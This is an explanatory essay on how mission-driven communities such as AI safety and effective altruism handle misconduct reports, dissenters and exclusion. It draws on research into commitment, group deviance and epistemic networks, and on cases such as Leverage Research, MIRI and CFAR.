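# How mission-driven research communities handle misconduct reports and dissenters

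## Reports, dissent and exclusion in communities built around a mission

A mission-driven community consists of people and organisations that share a goal they regard as morally urgent but have no single employer or governing body. Environmental campaigns and aid work often take this form, as does AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm. Members of such communities mistreat one another, quarrel over plans and notice dangers that others have missed, as people do everywhere. These problems are handled differently, however, because no personnel office covers everyone and members who believe that lives depend on the work have a reason to shield it from scandal and delay.

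A firm has a contract with each worker and a chain of command. Its managers can order an inquiry, require staff to answer questions and dismiss the person at fault, and a worker who loses the job usually keeps a home, a circle of friends and a profession. Universities have a weaker chain of command and more formal procedures. A scholar's standing also depends largely on peers at other universities, so a professor who falls out with the dean can go on publishing. Churches come closest to mission-driven communities in moral weight, but most have a creed, a membership and some office that can rule on who belongs, even if these are looser in independent congregations.

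A member of a mission-driven community may get wages from one organisation, a grant from another, housing from a friend and a reputation from an online forum. A quarrel in one of these settings can affect the others without anybody deciding that it should.

### A complaint, a disagreement and a warning

Much of the trouble starts when people confuse misconduct reports, dissent and whistleblowing. A misconduct report is a claim, made to someone expected to act, that a person broke a rule or harmed someone. Dissenters are members who openly disagree with the group's beliefs, strategy or leaders. Whistleblowers are insiders who tell someone able to act, inside or outside the organisation, about wrongdoing or danger.

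Some messages are clearly dissent rather than reports of misconduct, though others are harder to classify. For example, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that a movement central to AI safety is too entangled with the firms that build AI and too willing to let machines inherit the future, and that humanists should lead instead. This is a dispute about strategy that an inquiry into anyone's behaviour would not settle.

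In an invented case, Ruth tests AI models at a small nonprofit whose clients are AI companies. On a Tuesday she writes to the director that her team leader screamed at a junior tester and told him to delete the log of a bad result. She also writes that the nonprofit should stop taking money from the companies whose models it tests, and that the report due to a client on Friday states that a model refused every request for help with a pathogen, when it complied in two of forty runs.

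The claim about the team leader concerns what one person did, so someone who does not answer to him has to hear from him, the junior tester and any witnesses, and keep their names private in the meantime. That person also has to apply a standard of proof, which is how sure a decision-maker must be before finding against someone. The claim about company money accuses no individual. It calls for an open reply with reasons, and Ruth should be able to lose that argument and keep her job. Friday's report cannot wait until either claim is settled. The director can check it against the logs in an hour or so, and may have to hold it back before knowing who is right, since a few days' delay does little harm compared with a false assurance about a pathogen.

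If the director treats the whole letter as a policy dispute, the junior tester doesn't get the inquiry he needs, and the report goes out on Friday. If the director treats it all as a personnel matter, the confidentiality that protects the people involved also hides the danger. Readers who dislike Ruth's view of company money may also trust her account of the logs less. Splitting the letter into a policy dispute, a personnel matter and a warning has a drawback too, because the order to delete a log is part of both the inquiry and the warning, and whoever handles one needs to know about the other.

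Retaliation is harm that someone suffers for having reported or disagreed, such as dismissal, lost funding or shunning. If a rule protects only one kind of statement, an employer can say it acted because of another kind. If Ruth's contract lapses in the spring, for example, nobody may be able to tell which of her statements led to it.

### Who holds which powers in AI safety

About 1,100 people worked full time at AI safety organisations in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. These counts miss many academics who do similar work under other names. The people counted work in safety teams at companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at nonprofits that test models or study policy, in university groups and in government institutes. Much safety research now happens outside the core of dedicated safety organisations and their funders. One automated tally found 954 safety papers for 2026,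 of which only 150 had such an organisation or funder behind them. The powers described below most affect people inside that core, where jobs, money and friendships overlap.

Two movements supplied much of the core of the AI safety community. Effective altruism (EA) tries to do the most good with evidence and reasoning, and is a main source of AI safety's people and money. The rationalist community is the network around the forum LessWrong, concerned with good reasoning and risks from AI. In *EA Safety*, Rao (2026), a blogger who has watched the rationalists from nearby for almost twenty years, traces their growth from a single blog around 2006 into a set of institutions with real influence over AI. Neither movement has a membership list. Julia Wise of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the EA community, told TIME in 2023 that EA had no official leadership structure,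 roster or formal complaints process. CEA's Community Health team advises people who run into conflict or unfair treatment (CEA, *Community health and special projects*), but it has no authority over other organisations.

Authority therefore comes in pieces.

| Who | What they can do | Where their power stops |
|---|---|---|
| Employers: companies, nonprofits, universities | Investigate, discipline and dismiss staff | People they do not employ |
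| Hosts of conferences and shared offices | Refuse entry | Other people's events and offices |
| Moderators of LessWrong and the EA Forum | Limit posts, ban users | Jobs, grants and life offline |
| Funders | Decline or withdraw money, attach conditions | Day-to-day decisions inside a grantee |
| Members of a shared house | Ask someone to leave | Everything outside the front door |
| Police and courts | Compel evidence, punish crimes, award damages | Bad behaviour that breaks no law |

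Some accusations arise where no organization is responsible for handling them. TIME described a San Francisco house that regularly hosted EA events and where about a third of the residents were EAs, though it had no formal tie to the movement. In late 2021 a woman accused one of its two leaders, her former boyfriend, of sexual misconduct. He denied it and said the accusation came months after a messy breakup. With no employer or charity in charge, the residents argued over what to do in a shared online document, then brought in a product manager known locally as a mediator. The accused man eventually resigned as co-leader. Both the accuser and the house's other leader, who made an allegation of her own, filed police reports.

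Funders are the closest thing to a common authority, because most nonprofits and many individual researchers depend on a few of them. The largest by far is Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) put its giving across all causes at over $1 billion in 2025. A 2026 post by its staff, *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, said they expected to direct about that much to AI alone in 2026 and advise dozens of other funders. The post also listed access to private information about grantees as one of their advantages. Such information can help a funder identify a bad actor whom outsiders would miss, but it can also lead the funder to reject an application for reasons the applicant never learns.

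Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide for grant seekers and funders, lists the rest: about $250 million expected in 2026 from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI; $200 million through Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors; up to $100 million each from two smaller foundations; and $64 million through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Coefficient's share of the listed money is a little over half, down from around 70 per cent in 2025. In theory, then, a researcher whom one funder refuses has more places to apply than before.

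The funders and institutions listed here are less separate than they appear. Moskovitz supplied nearly half of SFF's main 2026 round and also backs Lightcone Commons, a new pooled fund that expects to grant about $45 million in its first round. Different people judge the applications at each, which gives an applicant some protection. Some people and organizations also hold several roles. Oliver Habryka, who launched Lightcone Commons, runs the nonprofit behind LessWrong, and CEA runs the EA Forum, large conferences and grant funds as well as its Community Health team. None of this proves that anyone has misused a position, but a member who falls out with one institution may find the same few people running or funding another.

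Funders do use their power to refuse grants. In October 2026, days after announcing its grants, SFF withdrew a recommendation for one researcher over public statements that it called "contrary to the values of SFF" (Manifund). People who want common rules now go to funders too. In *Discrimination in AI safety*, Lorenz (2026) announced that she and two colleagues were collecting confidential accounts of harassment and discrimination in AI safety and EA. They plan to ask Coefficient, Longview, SFF and others to require minimum standards of every organisation they fund. A funder that agreed could set rules for dozens of employers at once, but not for a shared house or a company that needs no grants.

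### Leaving, speaking and staying

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when a firm, party or club gets worse, a person can leave (exit) or press for improvement (voice). Loyalty is the attachment that makes someone stay and speak up when they could leave. The same discontent drives exit and voice, so easy exit tends to weaken voice. If unhappy parents can move their children to private schools, the public school loses the parents most likely to press for improvement, and its officials may welcome the drop in complaints. Hirschman thought the worst case was when leaving is easy enough to remove the complainers but too rare to force a change.

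The political theorist Brian Barry argued in 1974 that members make two separate decisions, whether to leave and whether to speak. This gives four outcomes: some stay and argue, some stay and say nothing, some leave quietly, and some leave publicly. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026, left publicly. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, disputes the popular account of the resignation but agrees that Coxon publicly announced he was leaving out of fear of what the AI companies were building. Quiet departures leave no such record, so leaders who see only the arguments and the public exits will underestimate how many people had doubts.

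A researcher in a mission-driven community can change employers and keep the same friends, forum and funder, but may lose all of them by leaving the community. Many of the women who spoke to TIME about sexual misconduct in EA asked for anonymity, and pointed to the small number of people and organisations that control desirable jobs. They risked being forced out if they spoke openly.

Political scientists who have built formal models on Hirschman's work conclude that voice works only when the speaker can leave without serious loss and the organisation needs the speaker to stay. A senior researcher whom several companies want to hire meets both conditions, while someone on a first six-month grant meets neither. A good objection is that the models assume people have already organised, and people who cannot leave have the strongest reason to organise. For example, a government that raises the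 price of water may face a revolt because nobody can stop buying it. Lorenz and her colleagues are attempting something similar by gathering many private accounts to put before funders, since no single account would have much influence.

### Four signs of epistemic health

Outsiders often use harsher terms. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) described a movement facing accusations of cult-like behaviour and alarmism. A group's epistemic health is easier to test than whether it is "cult-like". Epistemic health means how well a group's practices let true information and good criticism reach the people who need them and change what they believe. An observer can check four things that bear on it.

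One question is whether problems get reported at all. Wise told TIME that she had received roughly 20 complaints a year over seven years, ranging from uncomfortable comments to serious allegations. As she noted, nobody knows how many people belong to EA, so the figure can't be converted into a rate. A rise in complaints could reflect worse behaviour or more trust in the person receiving them. A long period without any complaints in a group of thousands is probably a bad sign.

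Reports must also reach someone who can act on them. In the invented case, Ruth's warning does no good if it stops with a colleague who cannot hold back Friday's report. A useful test is to follow a sample of reports and check whether each one reached a person with power over the subject of the complaint. Where authority is as scattered as it is in AI safety, a well-meaning listener may have no authority to act.

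Another consideration is whether criticism gets an answer, meaning a reply that addresses the claim and either offers a change or explains why none will be made. The number of replies does not matter. In November 2022 Keerthana Gopalakrishnan, then active in effective altruism (EA), wrote on an online forum for the movement that its culture was hostile to women. The post drew many replies. One commenter used the language of good reasoning to argue for keeping the complaint out of sight, writing that the post would "pollute the epistemic environment", and she took it down. TIME quoted the replies that alarmed her, so its article cannot show how typical they were.

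One test of how a community treats dissent is whether critics stay and keep their jobs, invitations and grants. A departure proves little by itself, because people leave for many reasons and a group may be right to exclude a critic who also harassed someone. It is more useful to compare how often members who criticised the group leave with how often similar members who did not criticise it leave. If critics leave at a much higher rate, the group loses their knowledge, and the remaining members will find it easier to agree.

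To explain results on these signs, an observer first has to understand how commitment leads groups to silence or punish their own members, and then what knowledge a group loses when critics leave or fall silent. The next step is to follow a report: how someone receives it, how an organisation investigates it, what changes when the accusation is public, and how sanctions, exclusion and return work. Communities handle disagreement differently, through forum moderation of persistent critics and channels for challenging leaders and funders. Warnings that insiders carry out of an AI company raise separate legal and safety questions. An observer can judge which practices the evidence supports only after examining all of these.

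## Why committed groups silence or punish their own members

A group that people can leave at any time lasts only if its members have reasons to stay, and several of those reasons also make it harder to complain. The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter looked for reasons people stay by comparing 30 nineteenth-century American communes, nine of which had survived for at least 25 years. In *Commitment and Social Organization* (1968), she reported that the lasting communes generally used more practices that bound people to the group than the short-lived ones did.

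Kanter sorted the practices into six kinds. Sacrifice means giving something up to belong, such as alcohol or sex, and people who have given up a lot are slow to conclude that joining was a mistake. Investment means putting in money, property or years that members cannot get back if they leave. Renunciation weakens ties that compete with the group, including those to family and old friends, while communion builds new ones through shared work, meals and ritual. Mortification means exposing your faults to the group and accepting its verdict. At Oneida, a commune in New York State, the member being criticized sat in silence while others listed his or her failings. Transcendence is the sense of belonging to something larger than yourself, often through a leader whom members credit with special insight. Kanter first called it surrender, and settled on the later name in her 1972 book *Commitment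 and Community*, which the podcast Talking About Organizations discusses in an episode of the same name.

Kanter compiled her list to explain why groups survive, but it also helps explain why their members stay silent. Someone who has given up a career, lives with colleagues and has confessed private failings to a supervisor has a lot to lose by objecting, and may also have stopped trusting their own objections.

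According to the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society*, sociologists have used the same idea to explain why Catholic religious orders shrank so fast, linking the decline to changes in the practices that had sustained commitment for centuries. Survival is a narrow measure of success, though, since a commune can endure because its critics left or stopped talking. In survey data from communities that exist today, whether a community reported progress towards its own aims depended more on how it made decisions than on anything else the researchers measured.

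### Why anyone accepts costly rules

In *Sacrifice and Stigma* (1992), the economist Laurence Iannaccone offered an explanation for why people join groups that make their lives harder. The benefits of belonging to a congregation or a commune depend on how much the other members contribute, so each member is tempted to take more than they give. A rule that seems pointless can drive out the people who give least.

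Suppose each member of a ten-person group gets one unit of benefit for every hour the average member contributes per week. Five members give ten hours and five give two, so the average is six and everyone gets six units. Then the group bans outside jobs. The five casual members have good jobs, so each loses ten units, while each committed member loses three. The average can never exceed ten hours, so no casual member can come out ahead by staying, and all five leave. The average rises to ten, and each committed member now gets ten units minus three, or seven. The ban leaves them one unit better off, even though it produces nothing itself.

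The ban also removed the five people who had the best prospects elsewhere and so could have objected to it with the least risk. The remaining members have learned to see rule-breaking as a sign of low commitment. If one of them later breaks a rule on principle, the others can't easily tell whether that person is a dissenter or a free rider.

Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested the idea on 83 nineteenth-century American communes, recording the restrictions and rituals each imposed. The results partly supported the theory, since religious communes that demanded more of their members lasted longer, but secular communes that demanded more did not. EA and the rationalist community are secular, so heavy demands on their members may drive people away without helping the movements last longer.

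### What happens to the odd one out

In 1951 the psychologist Stanley Schachter set up clubs of male students and had each club discuss what should happen to Johnny Rocco, a young delinquent awaiting sentence. Three people in every club secretly worked for Schachter. One agreed with the majority, one started at the opposite extreme and let the others persuade him, and one held that extreme position throughout.

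The students aimed most of their remarks at the holdout. In some of the close-knit clubs, the students who disliked him most stopped talking to him towards the end. When Schachter asked the students whom they would keep if the club had to shrink, they put the holdout last. They tended to give him the dullest committee work. They liked the man who changed his mind about as much as the one who had agreed all along. Students rejected the holdout most strongly in clubs whose members most valued belonging.

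Wesselmann and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2014. FORRT's *Deviation, rejection, and communication*, an entry in an open catalogue of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. Groups again voted against the holdout, but less strongly. The committee result did not replicate, and the pattern of remarks leaned the way Schachter had described. The basic finding has held up, but the effect is smaller than textbooks imply, and the participants were strangers with nothing at stake.

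Group members can also judge a bad member more harshly than an equally bad outsider. José Marques, Vincent Yzerbyt and Jacques-Philippe Leyens called this the black sheep effect in 1988, after asking Belgian students to rate likable and unlikable people who were either Belgian or North African. The students rated the unlikable Belgian lower than the unlikable North African, and the likable Belgian higher than the likable North African. A follow-up found the effect only for qualities that the group used to define itself. *Black sheep and expectancy violation* reports a later test in which White participants played a team game with a Black or a White partner. The partner's race reliably affected their judgements only when the partner played badly.

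The follow-up suggests that members of a community that prizes careful reasoning will be hardest on someone who appears to reason badly. A commenter accused Keerthana Gopalakrishnan of reasoning badly by telling her that her post on sexism would "pollute the epistemic environment."

### Hidden leaders and "trashing"

Schachter's students had known each other for less than an hour, but many members of a movement are friends. In *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, the feminist writer Jo Freeman (1972) argued that the women's liberation groups that prided themselves on having no leaders had them anyway. The leaders were friends who talked between meetings, shared a point of view and consulted one another before the group decided anything. Newcomers got into this circle more through background, personality or spare time than through ability. A woman with a full-time job could rarely attend enough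 meetings to have influence.

Freeman thought that every group would form these circles, that they were not conspiracies, and that most of the people in them meant well. She objected that nobody had given them their power, so nobody could take it away. A member who disagreed with a decision could not find out who had made it, let alone appeal. Formal rules would give everyone else some means of challenging the circle, though they would not get rid of it. She made one exception, for small groups of similar people with a single task, constant communication and interchangeable skills, which she thought could run well without formal rules. A five-person research team might qualify, but the core of AI safety, with its overlapping jobs, grants and friendships, is too large and too specialised.

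*The Dark Side of Sisterhood*, which Freeman published under her movement name, Joreen (1976), describes how such a circle of colleagues in Chicago pushed her out without ever telling her to go. They ignored her drafts, changed meeting dates without telling her and carried on after she spoke as if she had said nothing. When she asked about it, they told her nothing was wrong. One woman gave her five dollars towards a conference fare on condition that she told nobody. Another admitted in private that the group was treating her badly, but would not say so in public for fear of losing its approval.

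Jo Freeman used the word "trashing" for attacks on who a person is, as opposed to objections to something she did or believes. The accusations are too vague for the target to correct anything. Freeman suggested testing for trashing by defending the target when she is absent. If the others want to hear all sides, it is probably a real dispute. If they ask how anyone could defend her and begin to suspect the defender, it is probably trashing. Freeman thought bystanders had the most power to stop trashing, because it depends on isolating the target.

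Joreen also thought it was most common in groups that stressed personal change over institutional change, had vague goals, or could count only revolution as a victory. Her evidence was her own experience and the stories other women told her. The article drew more letters than any other *Ms.* magazine had published, nearly all from women who said it had happened to them, but women who had never seen it had little reason to write. Still, her risk factors are specific enough to check against other movements.

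### Belief in the group's own goodness

People judge their own black sheep harshly, yet charities often protect staff who behave badly. This may be because members are slow to recognise the black sheep. *Exploring the Dark Side of NGO Moral Goodness* argues that people in non-governmental organisations (NGOs), such as aid charities and campaign groups, can come to glorify their mission, their morals and their colleagues. It calls this the NGO halo, which takes three forms. Moral justification is the belief that the mission excuses the means. Moral superiority is the belief that the organisation's values outrank law and custom. Moral naivety is the assumption that good people work there, so nobody needs to check on them.

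*How Moral Goodness Drives Unethical Behavior* (2023) tested the idea using interviews with 34 NGO staff and volunteers and 151 cases of unethical behaviour. It linked 92 per cent of the cases to the halo: 45 per cent to naivety, 25 per cent to superiority and 22 per cent to justification. Naivety, meaning unguarded trust, was about twice as common as the belief that the end justifies the means, which is what critics of mission-driven groups usually look for.

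The interviews can't establish that idealism makes charities worse than other employers, because the researchers sorted the cases into their own categories and had no comparison group of ordinary firms. In *How the 'NGO Halo' Increases Risk of Unethical Practices*, De Bruin Cardoso, Meyer and Kaptein (2025) used a questionnaire they had built to measure the halo. People who idealised their NGO more also reported more unethical behaviour, and blind trust in colleagues was one of the links between the two. It is uncertain whether idealising an NGO leads to unethical behaviour or the reverse, since someone who has already bent a rule has a motive to think well of the cause. The beliefs that could produce a halo do seem common. In a 2023 survey of 256 charity employees, described in Rotterdam School of Management's *New research reveals how charities' moral goodness is associated with their unethical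 behaviour*, respondents strongly believed that their cause was "sacred".

Misconduct is harder to report when a group assumes that people with good intentions are safe. The listener has to accept both that a colleague did wrong and that this assumption was unreliable.

### Committed members who speak up

The psychologist Dominic Packer argued in 2008 that a group's most devoted members are often the ones who object, although the section so far suggests they should be the quietest. In his normative conflict model, some people break with a group's norms because they have stopped caring and are drifting away, while others challenge a norm because they care about the group and think the norm is harming it.

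Packer and a colleague later tested the model and found that people who identified strongly with a group recalled speaking up for the group's sake. In experiments, such people were willing to dissent after thinking about how a norm could hurt the group, but not after thinking about how it could hurt individuals. If that holds outside the laboratory, a committed member of a movement will readily argue about strategy but hesitate over a complaint that one person mistreated another.

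Packer and Schachter can both be right, because Packer measured willingness to speak and Schachter measured how others respond to the speaker. Other members may mistake a loyal critic for a disloyal one. *Redefining Loyalty* (2026), a study of how dissenters and onlookers judge loyalty, notes that groups often treat people who challenge their norms as traitors, or as people who no longer care. In that case, a member who objects out of devotion is punished as much as one who objects out of contempt, and is hurt more by it.

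Commitment also leads people to do work that few employers would pay for. In 2015 Jessica Taylor had job offers from Google and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies how to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. She took the MIRI job for less pay because she thought the problem mattered more. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Taylor (2021) counts some of her work there among her best, including a theory, with no obvious customer, of how a reasoner with limited computing power can assign probabilities to mathematical claims. Most of the essay, however, describes how badly things went.

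### Leverage Research, MIRI and CFAR

In 2011 Geoff Anders founded Leverage Research, a nonprofit with early ties to EA. Its members studied psychology, hoping to make people far more capable and thereby improve the world. The original project broke up in 2019. In September 2021 someone who had been friends with several members anonymously posted *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* on LessWrong, and a moderator vouched for the writer's standing. In October Zoe Curzi, a former member, published a personal account. A man who had spent a couple of months at Leverage in 2014 added his recollections under a post about it, *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research*.

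Curzi's account prompted Taylor to write hers. Taylor had worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 and attended events at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on clear thinking. She argued that most of what people found disturbing about Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR. Kanter's six practices give a way to compare these groups.

| Practice | Leverage, according to the anonymous poster and the 2014 visitor | MIRI and CFAR, according to Taylor and a former CFAR employee |
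|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice | Members "worked" about 80 hours a week | Taylor took a pay cut but did not face an overloaded calendar |
| Investment | No mention of members handing over money or property | No mention either |
| Renunciation | An agreement barred members from publishing almost anything | Taylor and others grew distant from family and old friends; the former employee's outside friendships deepened |
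| Communion | Perhaps half the members lived in one Leverage-run building | Taylor spent most of her social life inside the community |
| Mortification | Paid staff had therapy-like sessions with a "trainer" who also judged their work | Senior people led "debugging" talks about junior people's flaws |
| Transcendence | Members believed no other group had a workable plan to save the world | Several people said the world had no real chance without Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder |

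Investment in Kanter's strict sense was missing from both. Nobody signed over property, and people did leave. Taylor moved on from MIRI and kept many of her friends. Mortification was the most worrying feature at Leverage, because the same person could be an employee's therapist and boss, whereas employees can normally count on their boss not hearing what they tell a therapist. Curzi, whom Taylor quotes, wrote that people debugged those below them and never their superiors. Taylor remembered the same pattern around CFAR, where its head, Anna Salamon, did much of the debugging. She added to the essay Salamon's view that people there usually accepted those who did not want to change themselves.

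Leverage does not fit Freeman's theory well. It had a leader, a payroll and a ladder of trainers, so its members knew who held power, but they had nobody above Anders to complain to. The scene around MIRI and CFAR fits better. It had no clear boundary, and people from several organisations mixed at invitation-only events. Taylor observed that this made it hard to hold any organisation responsible when someone had a crisis. The scene's emphasis on remaking oneself and its goal, as large as saving the world, also match the risk factors for trashing. Taylor described people calling critics crazy, including a writer who had criticised EA. She also thought the group had made a scapegoat of a former CFAR employee, though she acknowledged that this person had been distrustful from the start.

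Taylor's description of disagreement inside MIRI resembles the first half of Schachter's experiment. She doubted that human-level AI was close, and colleagues put a lot of effort into changing her mind. One person in the community told her that if she disagreed with Yudkowsky, she must think she reasoned better than he did, an argument Taylor says Yudkowsky would reject. People also discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when such AI would arrive, arguing that open discussion would speed it up. MIRI's managers told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on.

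None of the classic theories covers secrecy about ideas that a group believes are dangerous, and this secrecy is hard to judge from outside. The group has an honest reason to restrict talk about those ideas, but the same restriction also hides poor work and unhappy staff. A fair test is whether members may criticise the secrecy without revealing the secrets. In Taylor's experience they could not, because she could not explain what she had been discouraged from saying without saying it.

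The clearest sign of a halo effect comes from CFAR. In 2018 two people accused a man who had volunteered and worked there of abusing them. A CFAR committee that had looked into earlier claims against him largely cleared him, and described him as an ally who shared CFAR's goals. The committee treated those shared goals as evidence in his favour, though they should have had no bearing on whether he was dangerous. After an outcry CFAR called its response "terribly inadequate", disbanded the committee and banned him from its events. He did not respond to a reporter's request for comment. A commenter on the Curzi discussion defended CFAR's leaders, writing that by their own public account they had not known of any abuse, had acted as soon as they learned of it and had admitted serious failures.

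### What the replies changed

Former members disagree about Leverage. The anonymous poster knew some who felt severely harmed and others who thought it a deeply worthwhile experiment, and declined to say which effect was larger. The former head of operations published a long defence of the project in December 2021. Taylor quotes one former member who gave Anders credit for shutting the group down once he realised he was out of his depth.

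Taylor's account met stronger resistance. Someone who had spent six years at CFAR and then MIRI wrote that the essay did not resemble their own experience, but added that this did not make it false. The most influential reply came from Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and popular blogger. Taylor had suffered a psychotic episode in October 2017, during which she took psychedelic drugs, and she described several other breakdowns in the same social circle. Alexander argued that most of these cases were linked by a set of people around Michael Vassar, a former head of MIRI who had become its critic, and that Taylor had left this out. Vassar disputed this. After the two men spoke, Alexander added that they agreed there had been a cluster of related cases around 2017 in one part of the rationalist network, but that Vassar denied being the cause.

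The score of Taylor's essay fell quickly after Alexander commented on it. According to *Occupational Infohazards*, her follow-up that December, it had dropped from above +200 to +61, while his comment had reached +382. The group may have been turning on a deviate, as Schachter might have seen it, or responding to information from Alexander that bore on her argument, as a group with good epistemic health would. The vote totals don't show which explanation is correct. The earlier votes count against the idea that the community simply silences critics, and Taylor said that its warm reception of Curzi's account had made it easier for her to write.

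In 2021 CFAR held an event where current and former staff tried to describe what had gone wrong in its past, and Salamon called it healing. A former curriculum director replied under the post about Leverage that he had declined his invitation because he did not believe he would be welcome or safe. He was not simply hostile to CFAR, since he also disagreed with many of the facts in a harsher account of the organization.

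None of this shows why people became ill. The six or ten psychiatric crises occurred in a network of hundreds of young adults, some of whom were taking psychedelics. The crises could have several causes, and nobody has compared their rate with that of a similar group. The first-hand accounts are better evidence of how people treated one another than of the effects of that treatment.

### Is it a cult?

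Émile Torres, a philosopher who once defended effective altruism (EA), calls it "a dangerous cult" in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026). Torres first cites Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who is serving 25 years in prison for fraud. According to Torres, the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of EA, steered Bankman-Fried towards getting rich so that he could give money away, then helped spread the false story that he lived modestly. Torres also accuses EA's leaders of preaching frugality while an EA umbrella charity secretly bought a manor house in Oxfordshire for $18.5 million.

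After FTX collapsed, MacAskill said that he had trusted Bankman-Fried and that, if Bankman-Fried had misused customers' money, it was a betrayal. The manor's backers said they bought it as a conference venue and could sell it again. Whether or not the purchase was justified, these charges mostly concern hypocrisy and weak oversight. The lasting communes Kanter studied bound members by making them give things up, which private jets don't do. Moral naivety fits the FTX affair much better, because people vouched for a donor partly on the grounds that he shared their cause.

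Taylor had more reason than most to use the word "cult", but she rejected it as the main frame. She thought it was too lenient on ordinary companies, which also damage people, and that the details of a group matter more than its category. Alexander worried that calling a group a cult implies its members can no longer reason their way out, an idea families have used to justify kidnapping adult converts to "deprogram" them. The anonymous poster preferred "high-demand group" and compared Leverage with a published checklist of such groups' features.

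EA as a whole scores low on Kanter's six practices. Someone can give to charity, read the EA Forum and attend a conference each year without encountering any of them in a strong form, apart from sacrificing some income. The practices are concentrated in smaller settings where people live with, work with and seek personal advice from the same few colleagues. Taylor quotes a commentator who had attributed the danger to a strong leader with an isolated subgroup and new norms, and who thought established rationalist communities prevented it. Taylor's essay is evidence that established institutions can develop the same problem.

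The 2014 visitor roughly rated how much several organisations distorted people's sense of reality. He gave Leverage about nine out of ten, and MIRI, CFAR, CEA, an Oxford research institute and several startups seven or less. These are one man's impressions, and he had a low opinion of Leverage's work. But he rated startups on the same scale, and he did not give the established organisations a zero.

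## What a group's knowledge loses when critics leave or fall silent

When people around MIRI discouraged Jessica Taylor from publishing her estimate of when human-level AI would arrive, other researchers lost one informed opinion. They had no way of noticing that it was missing, so anyone who compared the published estimates saw a little more agreement than existed. Similarly, if the people a colleague has hurt say nothing, everyone else goes on thinking well of him, and new recruits hear him praised by people who sincerely believe he is good.

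### What criticism needs in order to work

The philosopher Helen Longino (1996) argues in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* that data alone never settle a theory. Researchers need background assumptions to say what a result is evidence for, and an assumption that everyone shares is hard to notice. She therefore thinks objectivity depends on criticism between people with different viewpoints, and she names four conditions a community has to meet.

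Longino argues that a research community needs recognised public places where people can criticise evidence, methods and assumptions. The community's beliefs must change over time in response to this criticism, so tolerating it is not enough. The community also needs public standards that critics can appeal to. Under these standards, it has to attend only to criticism that bears on its goals. Members need equal intellectual authority, so that agreement comes from argument and not from political or economic power. This does not give everyone an equal say on every subject whatever their training.

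AI safety easily meets the first condition, since LessWrong carried both Taylor's essay and the accounts of Leverage. Uptake is harder to judge from outside. The field looks weakest on equal authority. The argument Taylor heard against disagreeing with Yudkowsky, for example, would settle a question about AI by comparing reputations. Funding adds a further complication, because when a grantee comes to share a large funder's view of which plans are promising, neither can easily tell how much the grantee was influenced by the arguments and how much by the grant.

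Longino based her conditions on an analysis of what objectivity requires. She did not measure whether communities that meet them are right more often. Simulations and experiments address that question more directly.

### How a well-connected group settles on the wrong answer

Kevin Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), imagines four medical researchers choosing between a familiar treatment and a new one. They put the chance that the new one is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, and each works on the treatment they think is better. The new treatment is in fact better, but the two researchers who test it both get slightly discouraging results, of a kind that is 40 per cent likely if the treatment is better and 60 per cent likely if it is worse. After all four share their findings, their estimates fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46, so nobody tests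 the new treatment again.

The chance of that bad luck is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. If the most optimistic researcher had not heard about the other's result, her estimate would have fallen only to about 0.56, and she would have continued and might have discovered the mistake.

Zollman then simulated small groups thousands of times. Groups in which each researcher saw only two neighbours' results settled on the better treatment more often than groups in which everyone saw all the results. The fully connected groups settled much faster, but a run of misleading results reached everyone at once and could lead them all to stop testing the new treatment, after which they got no more evidence about it.

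In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria, and concluded that earlier sightings came from contamination. He had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers and focused on stomach acid for over twenty years. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor who treated ulcers with antibiotics from 1958, could not get his results published, and the authorities eventually fined him. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later showed that a bacterium does cause most ulcers, and won a Nobel Prize in 2005. Hardly anyone had behaved badly, and Palmer's study was large, careful and widely known.

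*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reports that when the simulations were rerun with a wider range of settings, sparse networks helped in only a small part of that range. The simulations therefore do not show that researchers should hear less from one another. Zollman had compared treatments that work 50 and 50.1 per cent of the time. With ten researchers, each running 1,000 trials a round, the advantage of sparse networks shrank to under two percentage points when the better treatment worked 51 per cent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 per cent. Large groups gained almost nothing from sparse networks. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the sparse network always found the better treatment and the fully connected one did so 99.12 per cent of the time, but the sparse network took 1,977 rounds on average, compared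 with 20 for the fully connected one.

The effect therefore occurs only with few researchers, little data and options that are hard to tell apart. Even then, instead of withholding good data, Rosenstock and colleagues prefer remedies such as keeping some stubborn or exploratory researchers on the less popular theory and asking for more evidence before anyone abandons it. But Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, point out that whatever keeps a field diverse, including stubbornness, can also delay its agreement on a theory that works.

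Arguments about how to make advanced AI safe seem to fit the difficult case fairly well, since few people work on any one plan and there is little data. The comparison is still loose, because each simulated researcher gets an honest, countable result every round, while nobody can run a plan for surviving advanced AI a thousand times and count the successes.

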